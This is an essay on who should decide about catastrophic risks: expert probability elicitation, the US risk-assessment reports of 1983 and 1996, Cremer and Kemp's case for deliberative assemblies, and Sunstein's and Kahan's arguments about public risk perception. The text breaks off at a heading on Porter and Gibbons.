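# Who should decide on catastrophic risk: expert probability estimates, public deliberation and risk appetite

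## From expert judgement to public decision

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or all of it. Researchers discuss several possible causes, including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For many of these, specialists have published probability estimates, which give a number or range for how likely the catastrophe is within a stated time. Even with an estimate, someone has to judge whether the chance is worth taking, and people differ in their risk appetite, which is how large a chance of catastrophe they will accept for a given benefit.

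People disagree about who should make that judgement. One option is a deliberative body, such as a citizens' assembly or a legislature, which hears evidence, discusses it and reaches a collective judgement. The other is a technocratic process, in which appointed experts both assess the risk and decide what to do about it. Real arrangements often mix the two, and the mix can differ at each step from the first question put to an expert to the final decision.

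### Two kinds of probability

"There is a 1% chance" can mean two things. On the frequentist view, a probability is how often something happens. Insurers can price fire cover this way because houses burn down every year and there are records of how many. On the Bayesian, or subjective, view, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out a standard way to measure degrees of belief. Your degree of belief in an event is the price you would think fair, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. These prices have to be consistent with each other. If you put 2% on the first nuclear war of the century falling in this decade, 3% on its falling in the next, and only 4% on its falling in either, a bettor can sell you the two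 separate bets for 0.05, buy the combined bet from you for 0.04, and keep the difference whatever happens. But consistency is a weak demand, because someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 can both meet it. Bets on catastrophe are also peculiar because the winner may have no use for the winnings. For example, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet on the end of the world and stood to win a million pounds.

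Human extinction has never happened, so it has no observed frequency, and any estimate of its probability must be either a degree of belief or the output of a model based on events that have happened. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards, a term they use broadly for threats of extinction, the collapse of civilisation and comparable disasters. Some modellers take the record of small events, such as minor epidemics or solar flares, assume a curve that links size to frequency, and use it to estimate the chance of an enormous event. Others split the catastrophe into a chain of more familiar events and multiply the probabilities along the chain.

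Neither route removes the need for judgement. The historical record can mislead: if an asteroid of a certain size strikes with a probability of 0.004 a year, a century of observation will contain no strike about two times in three, and a simple count would give a risk of zero. A disaster that had wiped out humanity would also have left nobody to record it. Bayesians need a starting belief, and in most sciences the choice hardly matters because evidence soon outweighs it. Here evidence is sparse, so the starting belief has a large effect on the estimate. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or formal argument.

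### Following one estimate

Laboratories doing gain-of-function research on influenza alter the virus to learn what would make it more dangerous. This research is a convenient example because a government has to permit or forbid it. To decide, the government will want to know how likely the research is to start a global pandemic.

Somebody first has to define the event and the period. A pandemic that kills a million people is far more likely than one that kills a billion. The period matters as much, since a constant chance of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century. Definitions also involve some ethical judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), replying to a critic in *Existential Risk Assessment*, point out that a term like "existential catastrophe" can be normative, so using it is partly a judgement about how bad an outcome would be. Researchers can write the definition, but a legislature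 or an assembly could too, and laypeople probably need the least technical help at this step.

Several researchers, including Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, and Ron Fouchier, have modelled a pandemic as a chain of two events, a laboratory-acquired infection and a failure of biosecurity. According to Beard and colleagues, Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer differs from Fouchier's by a factor of more than ten million. Part of the difficulty is how to interpret old accident records, since Fouchier points out that safety standards have generally been rising. An agency that consults only one side has come close to choosing its answer, so whoever chooses the experts has real power, whether that is a ministry, a scientific academy or a citizens' assembly.

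The way expert estimates are combined can change the result. Suppose three experts put the chance of an infection at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it then escapes at 90%, 10% and 50%. Multiplying each expert's two estimates gives 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%. Taking the median estimate for each step first and then multiplying the two medians gives 25%. Whoever runs the exercise has to choose a rule, preferably before seeing which one gives the figure they want.

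### Expert elicitation and the Delphi method

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing probability estimates from specialists and combining them. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the military, developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial. According to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States.

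In this procedure, each expert answers a questionnaire alone instead of arguing face to face. A facilitator summarises the answers without names and sends the summary back, and the experts answer again. Anonymity keeps famous or forceful experts from dominating the group. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four rounds, in which anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half of the group's answers must defend it or reconsider. The group's opinion is a statistic, such as the median. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that opinions in most cases converged markedly from round to round.

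Convergence among experts is easy to mistake for accuracy. Experts may change their estimates because they have learned something or because they are tired of being the odd one out. RAND invented the Delphi method and later published Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment*, which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Later designers have tried to fix its flaws. Under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts argue openly without being pressed for consensus, and each then submits a final estimate in private. The statistician Roger Cooke developed another technique, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. This helps less than one would hope for unprecedented events, because nobody knows whether skill at the test questions carries over to them.

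Beard and colleagues describe an elicitation by David Manheim that shows how the practice can work. Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills 1 billion people. They were unused to thinking in probabilities and disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different, and had them imagine what properties such a disease would need. They then reached a reasonable degree of consensus. One still called the event impossible, but now argued that public health services would always stop the disease in time. None would be quoted by name, because they feared for their reputations. Manheim may have got the experts past a reflexive denial or led them toward an answer, and quite possibly did some of both.

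Even so, Beard and colleagues informally rate Delphi and similar methods above individual opinion and simple surveys for rigour and handling of uncertainty. They mark Delphi-type methods down for being slow and demanding to run.

### From the number to the decision

Much can go wrong in the next step, reporting the result. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001% and 7%. They complain that policymakers and the media tend to reduce such a range to its middle or one of its ends, or else conclude from its width that nobody knows anything and the risk can wait. Rowe and Beard argue that a top end of 7% is itself a reason to pay attention.

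A risk threshold is a stated probability of harm above which an activity may not go ahead. If the threshold is 1% a year, the ordinary midpoint of that range, 3.5%, fails. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, a natural choice for numbers that span several powers of ten, is about 0.08%, which passes. An official who reduces the range to one number for a minister's briefing could therefore settle the matter without anyone noticing. Setting the threshold is a more visible choice. A regulator, a legislature or an assembly of citizens could make it, and it depends on risk appetite, which no measurement can replace.

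The final step is to choose an action. In the influenza case, a government could ban the research, permit it, or permit it with stricter safeguards, and those safeguards would change the probability first under discussion. Some decisions don't need a full estimate. Rowe and Beard observe that a ranking may be enough to decide which of two dangers should receive money first.

### Assessing and managing: the 1983 report

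American regulators faced a version of this problem decades ago with chemicals that might cause cancer. After bitter disputes about saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress asked for a study of whether the scientific work should be separate from the policy decisions. The National Research Council, through which the US National Academy of Sciences advises the government, published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, widely known as the Red Book.

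Its committee divided regulation into two activities. Risk assessment uses the facts to describe a hazard's effects on people's health. It has up to four parts: establishing whether a substance causes a given harm, estimating how the probability of harm rises with the dose, estimating how much of the substance people encounter, and describing the overall risk and its uncertainty, which the committee called risk characterisation. Risk management weighs regulatory options, taking into account economic, social and political concerns. The committee urged agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between the two.

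The Red Book advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation, though people often remember it as calling for a strict separation of science and politics. The committee reasoned that assessors and managers need to talk to each other and that a new office would not produce any new data. It also conceded that risk assessment involves policy choices. Data on high doses in animals do not establish what low doses do to humans, so an assessor must choose how to extrapolate from one to the other. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". Officials sometimes separated science from policy more strictly. William Ruckelshaus, who headed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said in 1983 that risk assessment must rest "on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only" (quoted in Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment*, 1991). The EPA later said that it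 had built the Red Book's principles into its practice.

### Joining analysis and deliberation: the 1996 report

Thirteen years later, another committee of the Council proposed an alternative in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996). In the last part of the 1983 scheme, experts summarise finished science for whoever has to decide. The report's opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, calls this view seriously deficient, because an agency's science could be sound and still not address the questions relevant to the decision.

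The evidence was a series of expensive studies that had proved disappointing. The EPA had spent $6 million reassessing dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and had focused mostly on how strongly it causes cancer. But dioxin was only one of many hazardous chemicals involved in the decisions the study might inform, such as where to put a waste incinerator. The committee pointed out that the people involved might care more about property values, or about whether a district already had more than its share of toxic sites. Studies of whether a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would leak cost billions of dollars, but many Nevadans were asking why a state with no nuclear power plants should take the waste at all.

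So the committee wanted analysis and deliberation to run together from the start. Analysis uses rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions. Deliberation is discussion, reflection and persuasion among officials, scientists and the people the decision affects. Deliberation frames what to analyse, and each round of analysis informs the next round of discussion. In a 1992 and 1993 negotiation over chlorine by-products in drinking water, for example, the parties discovered that they lacked basic data on untreated water. They agreed on provisional limits and a rule requiring large suppliers to collect the data, and planned to revisit the limits later.

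The committee gave three reasons for broad participation: government needs the consent of the governed, laypeople know things that specialists don't, and people may trust a decision more if they helped make it. It added that scientific analysis cannot determine whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, and choosing between them is a value judgement about what is good, bad or worth risking. The same limit applies directly to decisions about catastrophic risk.

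The committee qualified its proposal. In the closing chapter, *Principles for Risk Characterization*, it insisted on protecting analysis from political pressure and accepted simple standard procedures for routine decisions, but it expected anyone who wanted to restrict participation to justify doing so. Deliberation was meant to help people understand a risk before an agency acts, not to give participants the final decision. In the chapter *Deliberation*, the committee admitted that there was little systematic knowledge of what works, and that wider deliberation takes time and money and can suit those who profit from delay.

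Both reports grew out of hazards with a location, a dose and a set of neighbours. A global catastrophe has none of these, and the affected parties are everyone alive and perhaps everyone who might live later. The division of labour is therefore open again, and there are four main answers:

- Experts should make the estimates, and a deliberative body should decide whether the risk is worth taking.
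- Deliberation should also reach into the estimates, because people other than the experts should have a say in the definitions and assumptions that produce them.
- Experts should both estimate the risk and decide what to do about it.
- Probability estimates for unprecedented catastrophes should not steer policy at all, whoever makes them.

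## The case for giving the estimates to deliberative bodies

One of the best-known arguments for democratic control of catastrophic risk came from researchers who study it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised their colleagues' methods and politics while working at research centres on the subject in Oxford and Cambridge. They reissued the paper as a book chapter under the same title in 2024.

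Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think it valuable to explore ways of living beyond the present human form. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live. Strong longtermists hold that, in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very long run. Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three, yet the combination has shaped the field's definitions, priorities and advice to governments. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs, and a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. They object that relying on a single unusual view is risky when nobody knows which view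 is right, though they don't claim that an unpopular moral view must be false.

### What Cremer and Kemp ask for

Cremer and Kemp want to democratise risk by sending policy recommendations through deliberative assemblies and then requiring approval from a wider pool of ordinary citizens. They also suggest assemblies on what futures people prefer, more surveys, and a more varied group of researchers. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of democracy, in which many people who think differently have equal power, discuss the matter and then combine their preferences, for example by voting. They treat democracy as a matter of degree.

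They want to keep the science of risk separate from the ethics, and they don't ask citizens to work out the probability of an engineered pandemic. The science covers what could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction and how likely it is, while the ethics covers how bad extinction would be and what kinds of society are worth having. They say that researchers needn't settle the ethics before they study the risks, and that the two kinds of work call for different skills and procedures.

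This is close to the Red Book's distinction between risk assessment and risk management. It concedes much to people who would leave the estimates with experts, but not everything, because Cremer and Kemp think risk analysis will always be somewhat subjective and want to democratise research as well as decisions. But they would democratise research mainly by changing who becomes a researcher and by making researchers state their assumptions. The assembly would receive the estimates and judge what to do about them.

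Some critics took the paper to be proposing that citizens' assemblies replace experts. Several of these critics belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers and funds much of the research on existential risk. One asked whether the same complaints apply to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors are highly educated and disproportionately Western, and whether a citizens' assembly should replace it. Defenders answered that the paper never proposed replacing experts, and that many countries hold citizens' assemblies on climate change without meaning to replace the IPCC. They also pointed out that the panel has hundreds of authors from around the world and works by consensus. The critic then withdrew part of the objection.

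A better objection was that if decisions about risk belong to the public, perhaps donors should hand their funds, including the $5 billion to $9 billion a year that philanthropists spend on climate, to governments. Defenders replied that democracy isn't the same as government. Even so, one of them thought democratic control of funding would be a mistake, because it would rule out projects that are unlikely to succeed and causes that most people ignore. The critic expected that an assembly free to set its own priorities would spend much less than is spent now on AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Others said there was no evidence for this, and that current spending is a poor standard when the dispute is about whether it is right.

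The objection seems much stronger against democratic control of grants than against democratic control of laws, because a donor can pay for better face masks without endangering anyone, whereas a government that permits dangerous experiments may endanger everybody.

### Consent and legitimacy

The simplest argument for involving the public is that people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. Cremer and Kemp give this as their reason for requiring citizens' approval. The argument would hold even if citizens judged probabilities badly and every expert estimate were perfect. Similarly, a patient decides whether to have an operation even though the surgeon knows the odds better.

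Cremer and Kemp argue that advice from scholars of catastrophe has been reaching people in power, even if these scholars only give advice. The UN Secretary-General had taken up the idea of existential risk in a report, Boris Johnson had cited the philosopher Toby Ord while prime minister, and a think tank was passing recommendations from prominent researchers to the British government.

Critics also objected that majorities have often been terribly wrong, for example about slavery and the rights of women, and that reformers such as Bentham and Mill began in the minority. This is a good reason not to treat majority opinion as evidence of moral truth. It is a weaker objection to the argument from consent, since a patient may refuse an operation even for bad reasons.

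The bigger problem is that a vote isn't consent. The patient can say no, but someone who is outvoted bears the risk anyway, and so do foreigners, children and people not yet born. Refusing a risk can also kill people who didn't agree to the refusal, for example if an assembly bans influenza research that would have helped to stop a later natural pandemic. So the argument gives a reason to widen the group that decides, but no group that anyone could convene would have the consent of everyone at risk.

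Governments coerce people when they make decisions about risk. If they ban an experiment, they may imprison a scientist who continues it, and if they permit it, they make the laboratory's neighbours live with the danger. On a view that Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls developed in different ways, such coercion can be legitimate without citizens' actual consent, but only if the government can justify it with reasons that citizens can examine and could, at least in principle, accept. *The 'Better Argument' in Legitimate Risk Governance* applies similar ideas to disaster risk. It criticises proposals to let experts make "rational" decisions for the public as impractical and hard to reconcile with political legitimacy. The chapter defends deliberation partly as a way to reduce the influence of distorted perceptions, without assuming that the public sees risks accurately.

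Suppose a panel of experts puts the chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic at 0.01% a year and declares this acceptable. A citizen can reasonably ask what the panel counted as a pandemic, how it reached the figure, and why 0.01% is low enough. Expertise in virology helps with the first two questions but doesn't answer the third, so citing the panel's expertise doesn't give the citizen a reason they can examine for accepting the risk.

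This is a strong argument against experts deciding in private, but a weaker one for assemblies. An agency could publish its reasoning, invite challenges and answer to an elected legislature. Critics of Cremer and Kemp mentioned independent central banks, which seem to produce better results despite being undemocratic. In many countries, though, politicians set the bank's goal and officials choose the interest rate, which is itself a division of labour. Assemblies also have a legitimacy problem, because a lottery picks the hundred or so members, and most citizens never chose them and cannot vote them out. Nor should a government publish its reasoning in full when that would include, for example, a detailed account of how to make a virus more dangerous. On balance, the argument from legitimacy seems to favour giving a legislature the final decision, perhaps with an assembly advising it.

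### Values in the definitions and the sums

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers did much to found the field, defines existential risk to include both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. On this definition, an existential catastrophe could happen without anybody dying. Many people would be delighted with a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years but technology stops making major advances, yet the definition would cover that future too, as Cremer and Kemp point out.

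What a probability estimate means depends on how the catastrophe is defined. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. That figure includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation, but the media have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction.

Ord hopes humanity will first reduce the risks to a safe level and leave the argument about values to a later "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that you can't tell what threatens humanity's potential until you have some idea what that potential is. They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, which limits their argument. People with very different ideals can agree on what counts as a pandemic that kills a billion people, and experts can estimate how likely one is. The case for public involvement is much stronger when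 "catastrophe" also covers stagnation or a bad form of government.

People who agree on the definition and the estimate can still disagree about policy. Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk this century. According to Cremer and Kemp, he recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Someone who cared less about technological progress could accept the same estimate and prefer a moratorium.

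Expected-value calculations can hide this kind of disagreement. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation in which Bostrom assumes a 1% chance that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ people, which makes 10⁵² people in expectation. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is then worth 10³² lives. If we count only the 8 billion or so people alive now, the same cut is worth less than a billionth of one life. The two results differ only because of a moral judgement about whose lives count.

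Cremer and Kemp consider expected value a useful theoretical tool, but they distrust it when probabilities are low and highly uncertain, because the resulting number can make a personal value look like a measurement. Their concern is a good reason to publish the inputs, but not for the public to avoid expected values, since an assembly could choose its own weights and ask analysts to recalculate. The philosophers Rudner, Jeffrey and Steele have all contributed to a further dispute over whether the probabilities themselves can be free of value judgements.

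### Do diverse groups judge better?

Cremer and Kemp also make the bolder claim that democracy would make judgements about catastrophic risk more accurate. They rely on Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which found that a team of randomly selected problem solvers outperformed a team of the best individual performers. The usual slogan for this finding is "diversity trumps ability".

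The theorem that accompanies this result is simpler than it looks. This example is adapted from *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023). A problem has four possible answers, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Each solver starts from one of them and either improves it or leaves it alone. Ann can get from 25 to 50 and from 75 to 100, but she gets stuck at 50. Bob can only get from 50 to 75. Ann averages 75 points across the four starting points and Bob averages 68.75, so Ann is the better solver. If they take turns, they always reach 100. Two Anns do no better than one, because under the model's assumptions a copy gets stuck wherever the original does.

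Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes fails, that every answer except the best one can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver is better than all the others. They draw solvers at random, with repeats allowed, so a large enough random team will contain every type and always find the best answer. They form the rival team from the top performers in a much larger draw. These will all be copies of the single best type, which sometimes fails, so the random team does better.

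In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson uses a die to explain how the theorem that diversity trumps ability gets its result. If each face stands for one type of solver, fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team with all six types. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty will almost certainly produce fifty copies of the same solver. Thompson concludes that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It also omitted a condition it needs, that no two answers have the same value. And it doesn't apply to an employer choosing between distinct applicants, because applicants can't be copied, and if they could, the copies would divide up the work.

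Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which holds up better. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, using a ring of 2,000 points of random height. Each solver looked for high points using three step lengths between 1 and 12. Over 1,000 rings, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best, and the random team did better 97.6% of the time. The best solvers on a given ring tended to use the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

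Thompson attributed the random teams' success to randomness, because teams picked for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random team. Grim and colleagues reject this, since some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismisses most of Thompson's criticisms but finds the discussion of randomness valuable.

The more important finding for comparing citizens with experts is that the "best" solvers in this simulation aren't really experts. The heights are random, so success on one landscape doesn't predict success on the next, and the top solvers are mostly lucky. Grim and colleagues then made the landscapes smoother by giving neighbouring points similar heights. Skill now carried over from one landscape to another, and groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups.

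Catastrophic risk may resemble the random version, if expert skill doesn't carry over to unprecedented events. But both versions require the team to recognise a better answer when somebody finds it. Ann and Bob can both see that 75 beats 50, but nobody can check whether 1% is a better estimate of the chance of extinction than 0.1%. A group could therefore discuss a bad estimate for weeks and still keep it.

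Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, extends the argument from small teams to whole populations. She treats deliberation as problem solving, where diversity matters more than ability, and majority voting as prediction, where the two matter equally. Including more people tends to bring in more ways of thinking, so she expects democracies to choose better than any small group. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), a critique of her later book, notes that her case relies heavily on the work of Hong and Page.

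The claim about prediction comes from algebra. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Say the true chance of some event is 6% and two people guess 2% and 8%. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The variance is 9, so the group's guess of 5% has a squared error of 1. If they guess 0% and 10% instead, the variance rises to 25, but the average squared error rises to 26, so the group's error is unchanged. Romaniega makes the general point that you can't add diversity and assume that individual errors stay the same. He also proves an "ability trumps diversity" theorem by changing the assumptions of the original. He doesn't think his theorem describes politics either, only that the conclusion depends on the choice of assumptions.

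Landemore accepts that majority voting amplifies mistakes that most citizens share. She considers the worst cases unlikely in a free society that encourages dissent. This is harder to believe about catastrophes, because hardly anyone has experienced one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein favours a larger role for experts, partly because people misjudge rare dangers in predictable ways.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. This seems right, and Cremer and Kemp treat diversity's advantage as far more settled than it is. They would do better to claim only that researchers with similar backgrounds may share blind spots that outsiders would notice. That is plausible, but a more varied panel of experts might fix the problem without an assembly.

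### Emergency powers and public caution

A government that believes extinction is near could use that belief to justify almost anything. Cremer and Kemp use the name "Stomp Reflex" for the tendency of governments to meet a crisis with emergency powers, which then outlast it. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions still underpinned mass surveillance years later. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and seventy million people would be dead in twenty-five minutes.

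Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that, after controlling for the size and severity of the disaster, more people died when the executive used more emergency provisions. This is weak evidence that using the provisions caused the deaths, since governments that cope badly may be quicker to use them.

Cremer and Kemp also worry about proposals from researchers. Bostrom has described a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that the state can stop anyone trying to build a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens would restrain such plans. They find it very unlikely that a diverse group would sacrifice a billion living people to improve humanity's chance of an intergalactic future by a minute amount. They also argue that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely.

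The American examples are awkward for them, though, because an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act and voters choose the president who can launch the missiles. If democracy is to restrain emergency measures, it probably has to do so before the emergency, since neither a legislature nor an assembly could do much in Nixon's twenty-five minutes. In a quiet year, either could decide which powers a government may use in a pandemic, who can review them and when they lapse.

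Cremer and Kemp add that citizens are often more averse to risk than their governments. They point to surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and to climate assemblies that recommended sweeping measures. They also mention the common complaint that the public is far too risk-averse about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

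The last two examples may count against them. Voters who close a nuclear plant because they fear an accident may get a coal plant in its place, which would add to the climate risk that Cremer and Kemp want to reduce. A country that refuses a drought-resistant crop could be more exposed to famine. People can be very cautious about a technology without being cautious about catastrophe. An assembly's caution would lower the overall risk only if its members compared the danger of each option with that of the alternatives, and for that they would depend heavily on whoever supplies the estimates.

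## The case for leaving the decision with experts

Defenders of a technocratic process often begin by complaining that ordinary people fear the wrong things, that politicians spend money in response to those fears, and that people die whom the same money could have saved elsewhere. Stephen Breyer, an American judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, made this case in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), partly with an example from his own courtroom.

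The last company in a long lawsuit over a New Hampshire waste dump was resisting an order to remove the final traces of pollution by burning the soil, which would cost about $9.3 million. The dump was already clean enough for children to eat a little of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm, and burning would have raised that to 245 days. But the site was a swamp where no children played, and nobody seemed likely to build on it.

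Breyer blamed a cycle in which alarming news frightens the public and Congress responds with demanding laws. Agencies that have to regulate on thin evidence then choose cautious assumptions, which produce more alarming numbers. Breyer wanted a small corps of senior civil servants, with experience in several agencies and in Congress, to compare risks across the whole government and move money from the trivial ones to the serious ones. They would need prestige and a good deal of protection from politicians.

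### Probability neglect and availability cascades

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) explained misdirected fear by arguing that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on the outcome and give little attention to how likely it is. His clearest evidence is a study by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment. When the experiment carried a risk of a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. When the risk was a short, painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so making the shock 99 times as likely raised the median by less than half.

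Sunstein also ran an experiment on 83 law students, about the risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read a plain description of the cancer and others a gruesome one. When the risk rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the average payment rose by 173% among students who read the plain description and by 81% among those who read the gruesome one. The difference was in the direction he predicted but wasn't statistically significant, so the main evidence is still the shock study. Even with the plain description, the average payment less than tripled when the risk rose tenfold, so people seem to handle small probabilities badly even when they are calm.

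Fear can also spread from person to person. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this can make a fear self-reinforcing. As more people voice the fear, everyone hears more examples and the fear seems more plausible. Some people join in because they assume the others know something, and some because disagreeing would make them unpopular.

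Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a buried chemical dump. The canal overflowed in 1976, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The EPA reported that these levels were not at all threatening. Residents read frightening newspaper stories, and one of them, Lois Gibbs, went door to door organising protests. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. The other residents naturally wanted to know why they were supposed to be safe. The governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

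In 1980 somebody leaked a study before the EPA could have other scientists review it. The study had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Other scientists later discredited the study, and a panel that reviewed all the evidence endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but by then this made little difference. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and Congress passed an expensive law on toxic waste sites that year. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that by telling such a vivid story they are exploiting their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic.

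In "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein propose giving civil servants more protection from sudden public demands, having scientists review the evidence before agencies act on it, and setting up a public database of risks. They accept that these cascades, in which a risk seems more likely the more people talk about it, can also do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

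I would add two qualifications to the lesson they draw.

Officials were part of this cascade. The health commissioner published a report calling Love Canal a "time bomb", and the Justice Department commissioned the chromosome study. With catastrophic risk, however, the availability heuristic probably makes people worry too little, because nobody can remember a human extinction. Sunstein notes that people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and drop it as the memory fades, and in *Worst-Case Scenarios* he treats neglect as a problem alongside hysteria. Experts in charge of catastrophic risk might therefore spend more than the public would ask for, whereas Breyer's experts would often have spent less.

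### Are lay fears mistakes or values?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and three colleagues replied to Sunstein in 2006, in a dispute that *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) examines. Kahan argues that people judge how dangerous an activity is partly by whether it fits their picture of a good society. Someone who admires business and dislikes government interference tends to think industrial pollution is fairly safe, while someone who sees industry as a source of injustice tends to think it dangerous. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that regulators who dismiss such fears as irrational are overriding citizens' values.

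One of Kahan's later experiments suggests that careless thinking doesn't explain all disagreement. Participants had to work out what a table of results from a fictional study showed. When the study was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When it was about gun control, being good with numbers helped a great deal if the correct answer suited the participant's politics and hardly at all if it didn't. But on some other risks, such as food colouring and mobile-phone radiation, Americans who know more science tend to agree with the experts, whatever their cultural outlook.

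Sunstein holds that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". In *Misfearing* (2006), his answer to Kahan, he argued that cultural influence itself causes blunders, because people trust those around them and let their commitments affect how they see the facts. A belief held for political reasons can still be false. Kahan and his co-author Paul Slovic then conceded that they had overstated their position if they had seemed to want democracies to respect every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken.

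Christiansen and Hallsson suggest asking what people would want if they believed the facts. Suppose a group wants to ban a harmless chemical because they think it is poisonous. If they would drop the demand on learning that the chemical is harmless, a government that ignores the demand hasn't overridden their values. If they would still want the ban, their real motive is probably dislike of the industry, which is a poor reason to ban something harmless.

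This seems to favour Sunstein, but only where experts have established the facts. Christiansen and Hallsson point out that when the science allows several answers, scientists have no special authority to choose the one that policy should use. It is hard to say what would count as a blunder in the case of gain-of-function research, where published estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million.

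### Speed, secrecy and short horizons

Officials can also act faster than the public can deliberate, which would matter even if citizens judged risks perfectly. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month, and a citizens' assembly usually needs several weekends just to hear the evidence. Officials have to be able to close an airport without convening an assembly first. But a legislature can set emergency rules in advance, so the need for speed supports expert control of the response more than of the policy.

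Secrecy matters where the details are dangerous. In 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity read two unpublished papers on making bird flu spread between mammals, and at first recommended that the journals leave out the methods. A hundred people chosen by lot would be much harder to vet, and any of them could leak the details. But outsiders can't correct mistakes in work they can't see. Legislatures partly solve this by letting a few members read secret files on behalf of the rest, as intelligence committees do.

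Politicians want to be re-elected, so they prefer policies whose benefits voters will notice soon, and they can leave the burdens to later generations, who can't vote them out. When a programme succeeds in preventing a pandemic, voters don't notice the benefit. Appointed officials don't face elections, though they still depend on yearly budgets and on the politicians who appoint them.

### Porter and Gibbons on equal political liberty

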